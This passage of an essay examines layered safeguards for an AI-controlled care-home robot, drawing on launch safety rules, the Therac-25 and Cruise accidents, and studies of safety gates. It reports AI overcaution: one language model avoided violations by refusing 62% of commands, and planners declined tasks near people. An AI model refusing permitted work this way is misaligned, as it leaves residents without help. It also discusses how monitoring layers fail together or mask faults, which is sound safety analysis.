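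The risk limits determine how large the protected areas must be. The operator has to keep aircraft out of a zone large enough that the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft is no more than 1 in a million. The robot's risk allowances determine its safety margins in the same way.

During a rocket flight, boundaries around the planned path act as hard limits. If the rocket crosses one, a flight safety system can end the flight, whatever the guidance computer commands. Ending the flight is itself dangerous because it scatters debris, so engineers have to place the boundaries where the flight would end early enough for the debris to miss populated areas. Stopping a robot that is carrying hot tea takes similar planning, because it has to stop where it can put the cup down.

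The launch rules also address a weakness of risk budgets, which can permit a disaster if it is unlikely enough. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 200,000 chance of a failure that would injure ten people. The expected number of casualties is 0.00005, half the budget. *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort IAC Washington*, a paper on the proposal that led to the present rule, describes an additional measure, the expected number of casualties if a failure occurs, which is 10 in this example. Under the proposal, this measure determined whether a rocket needed a flight safety system and when that system had to end the flight. A care home could likewise require an extra safeguard against any failure that could kill a resident, however rare.

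The comparison has limits. Launch staff can clear an area or postpone a flight, while Mrs Lee lives where the robot works. The three launch safeguards also all depend on predictions of where debris will fall. If those predictions are wrong, the boundaries, closed areas and casualty estimates may all be wrong.

### Two accidents

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. At least three died as a result.

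The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by hitting a metal target with a beam about 100 times as strong. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire without the target in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

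At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not register the change properly, and the strong beam fired with no target in its path. The resulting overdose overwhelmed the sensors that should have revealed it, so the display showed that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator resumed the treatment, and the beam struck the patient again.

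The Therac-20's software contained the same fault, but there it only blew a fuse. This hardware safeguard protected patients but also helped to hide the fault. The manufacturer's safety analysis largely ignored programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Using a number that small in a layer of protection analysis would make almost any system appear safe.

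In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise, with technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Their 2024 report found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision. The software had also lost track of the woman, although a side camera still showed her legs.

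No speed limit would have prevented this, since the car was moving slowly. A rule against driving into people didn't help because the software no longer detected a person there. Pulling over was an approved fallback and is sensible after many collisions, but the choice of fallback depended on the same mistaken assessment of the scene as the obstacle check.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay still after such a collision. In its recall notice, the company estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would probably not reveal a combination that rare.

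If the care-home robot touches something it can't identify, it should not resume moving just because the camera shows a clear path. A pressure-sensitive skin could independently detect that someone is still in contact with the arm. Holding still can also be wrong, because the arm may be trapping a hand. In that case, the robot should relax its joints enough for a person to push the arm away.

### The case for separate safeguards

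Kim and colleagues argue that robots with large AI models need several separate safeguards outside those models. They distinguish three aspects of safety: whether a movement is physically safe, whether a decision suits the situation, and whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. A collision filter can't determine whether handing someone a knife is appropriate, and a language model that can is too slow to prevent a collision. Safety training for the planner helps in ordinary cases but doesn't block a dangerous command when the planner makes a mistake.

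Separate modules are also easier to test and replace. If the care home starts using a new kind of insulin pen, staff can add it to the denylist without retraining the VLA or recertifying the speed controller.

Google DeepMind also uses layers, which it divides into semantic, physical and operational safeguards. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but together they help to prevent accidents. Parada describes the approach in Gemini Robotics 2 as combining traditional physical safety measures with safety frameworks for AI. Neither account includes a figure for how often all the layers fail at once.

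Safeguards may fail together more often than expected, because parts of the system are related. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planner and a vision-language-action model that both inherit their general knowledge from Gemini. It also describes a layered safety mechanism in which the system reasons explicitly about safety violations. If Gemini has learned something false about which household chemicals are safe to mix, both models may share the error. A physical limit that doesn't depend on Gemini therefore adds more protection than another round of reasoning by a related model.

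The main objection to adding layers is that their false alarms add up. If three checks each independently refuse 5% of safe tasks, together they refuse about 14%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that caution accumulates when every module applies its strictest standard. Their remedy is for the modules to cooperate, as in the hot-pan example, where the plan gate accepts a plan if the motor gate can enforce a suitable distance.

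A model can also appear perfectly safe because it is extremely cautious. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, one language model broke no rules in simulation but refused 62% of commands.

Zhu and colleagues found a related problem on a physical arm. With the gates and the shared policy, four planners, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 11 of 13 tasks safely and caused no harm. The other two tasks, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing over a small knife, required the arm to work close to a person. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation, but none of the four planners managed either one on the arm, with or without the gates, so the gates were not the main cause. A care-home robot that avoided harm by avoiding people would be of little use to Mrs Lee. Thirteen harmless runs are also compatible with a true harm rate of up to about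 20%.

Delay is a weaker objection if the reviewers are fast. In the same study, the three gates and the shared policy lengthened the average simulated task by less than 2% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Layers can also hide faults, as the Therac-20's fuses did. If the motor gate corrects 50 dangerous commands a week, the care home may see a perfect safety record and conclude that the planner is safe. The home should log every correction and have someone investigate when the number rises, because otherwise staff may not learn how much they relied on the gate until it fails.

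Each check has obvious blind spots, so the argument against relying on a single one is convincing. That argument doesn't establish how many checks a robot needs. Only experiments can show whether adding another prevents enough harm to justify the extra refusals.

### Taking the layers away one at a time

No published study appears to have tested a robot with hard limits, a denylist and a cumulative budget, then removed each in turn. Zhu and colleagues analysed decision logs instead of removing their own gates one at a time, which would have required thousands of extra runs. In simulation, the gate that reviews instructions blocked about half of the unsafe goals. The two strongest OpenAI planners in the study, guided by the shared policy, each refused the rest.

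Temel comes closest, with a simulated warehouse robot that has three automatic checks. The structural check looks for gaps and circular steps in the planner's reasoning. The physical check enforces distances from people and limits on force and movement. The semantic check compares the reasoning with known facts and measures how far five separately generated plans agree. Temel measured the share of unsafe outputs with different combinations of these checks.

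| Checks in use | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
| Structural | 14.5% |
| Physical | 9.3% |
| Semantic | 11.2% |
| Structural and physical | 12.7% |
| Structural and semantic | 9.2% |
| Physical and semantic | 5.8% |
| All three | 2.4% |

If the checks missed problems independently, all three together would leave about 4.5% of outputs unsafe. The measured 2.4% is lower, which suggests they tend to catch different problems. Oddly, the physical check alone leaves 9.3% unsafe, but adding the structural check raises this to 12.7%. An extra check shouldn't make the robot less safe, so either the two interfere with each other or one of the figures is unreliable. Temel, the sole author, has applied for a patent on the design, so an independent replication would be valuable.

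Yang and colleagues tested the modules of LabGuard in a simulated pouring task with a deliberately weak robot policy. Without safeguards, the robot committed 2.8 violations per run and succeeded 10% of the time. A filter that enforced limits on speed, joints and workspace cut violations to 0.9 and raised success to 30%. With all the modules, violations fell to 0.6 and success rose to 40%.

The filter therefore provided most of the benefit. Together, the modules also prevented fewer violations than their separate results would predict. If each had removed its share independently, about 0.3 violations per run would have remained, half the measured number. The module that scored the risk of individual steps did not improve the success rate on its own. This is weak evidence about a cumulative budget, which depends on a running total and the power to stop the robot.

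*CoFreeVLA* (2026) shows why a test should also vary what happens after a refusal. It describes a gate that predicts collisions for two-armed robots and was tested in 150 trials per configuration. The gate alone reduced collisions but left blocked robots with no way to return to a safe path. Adding a recovery movement reduced collisions further and increased the share of tasks completed.

A full test of the care-home robot's three safeguards would need eight configurations, from none of them to all three. Each run would have to last a whole shift, because the risk budget has little effect until risk has built up. If a safeguard reduced the chance of a harmful contact from 1 in 100 shifts to 1 in 1,000, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 1,100 shifts per configuration, or almost 9 million arm movements across all eight. That is practical only in simulation, where the result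 would depend on how realistically the simulated residents moved.
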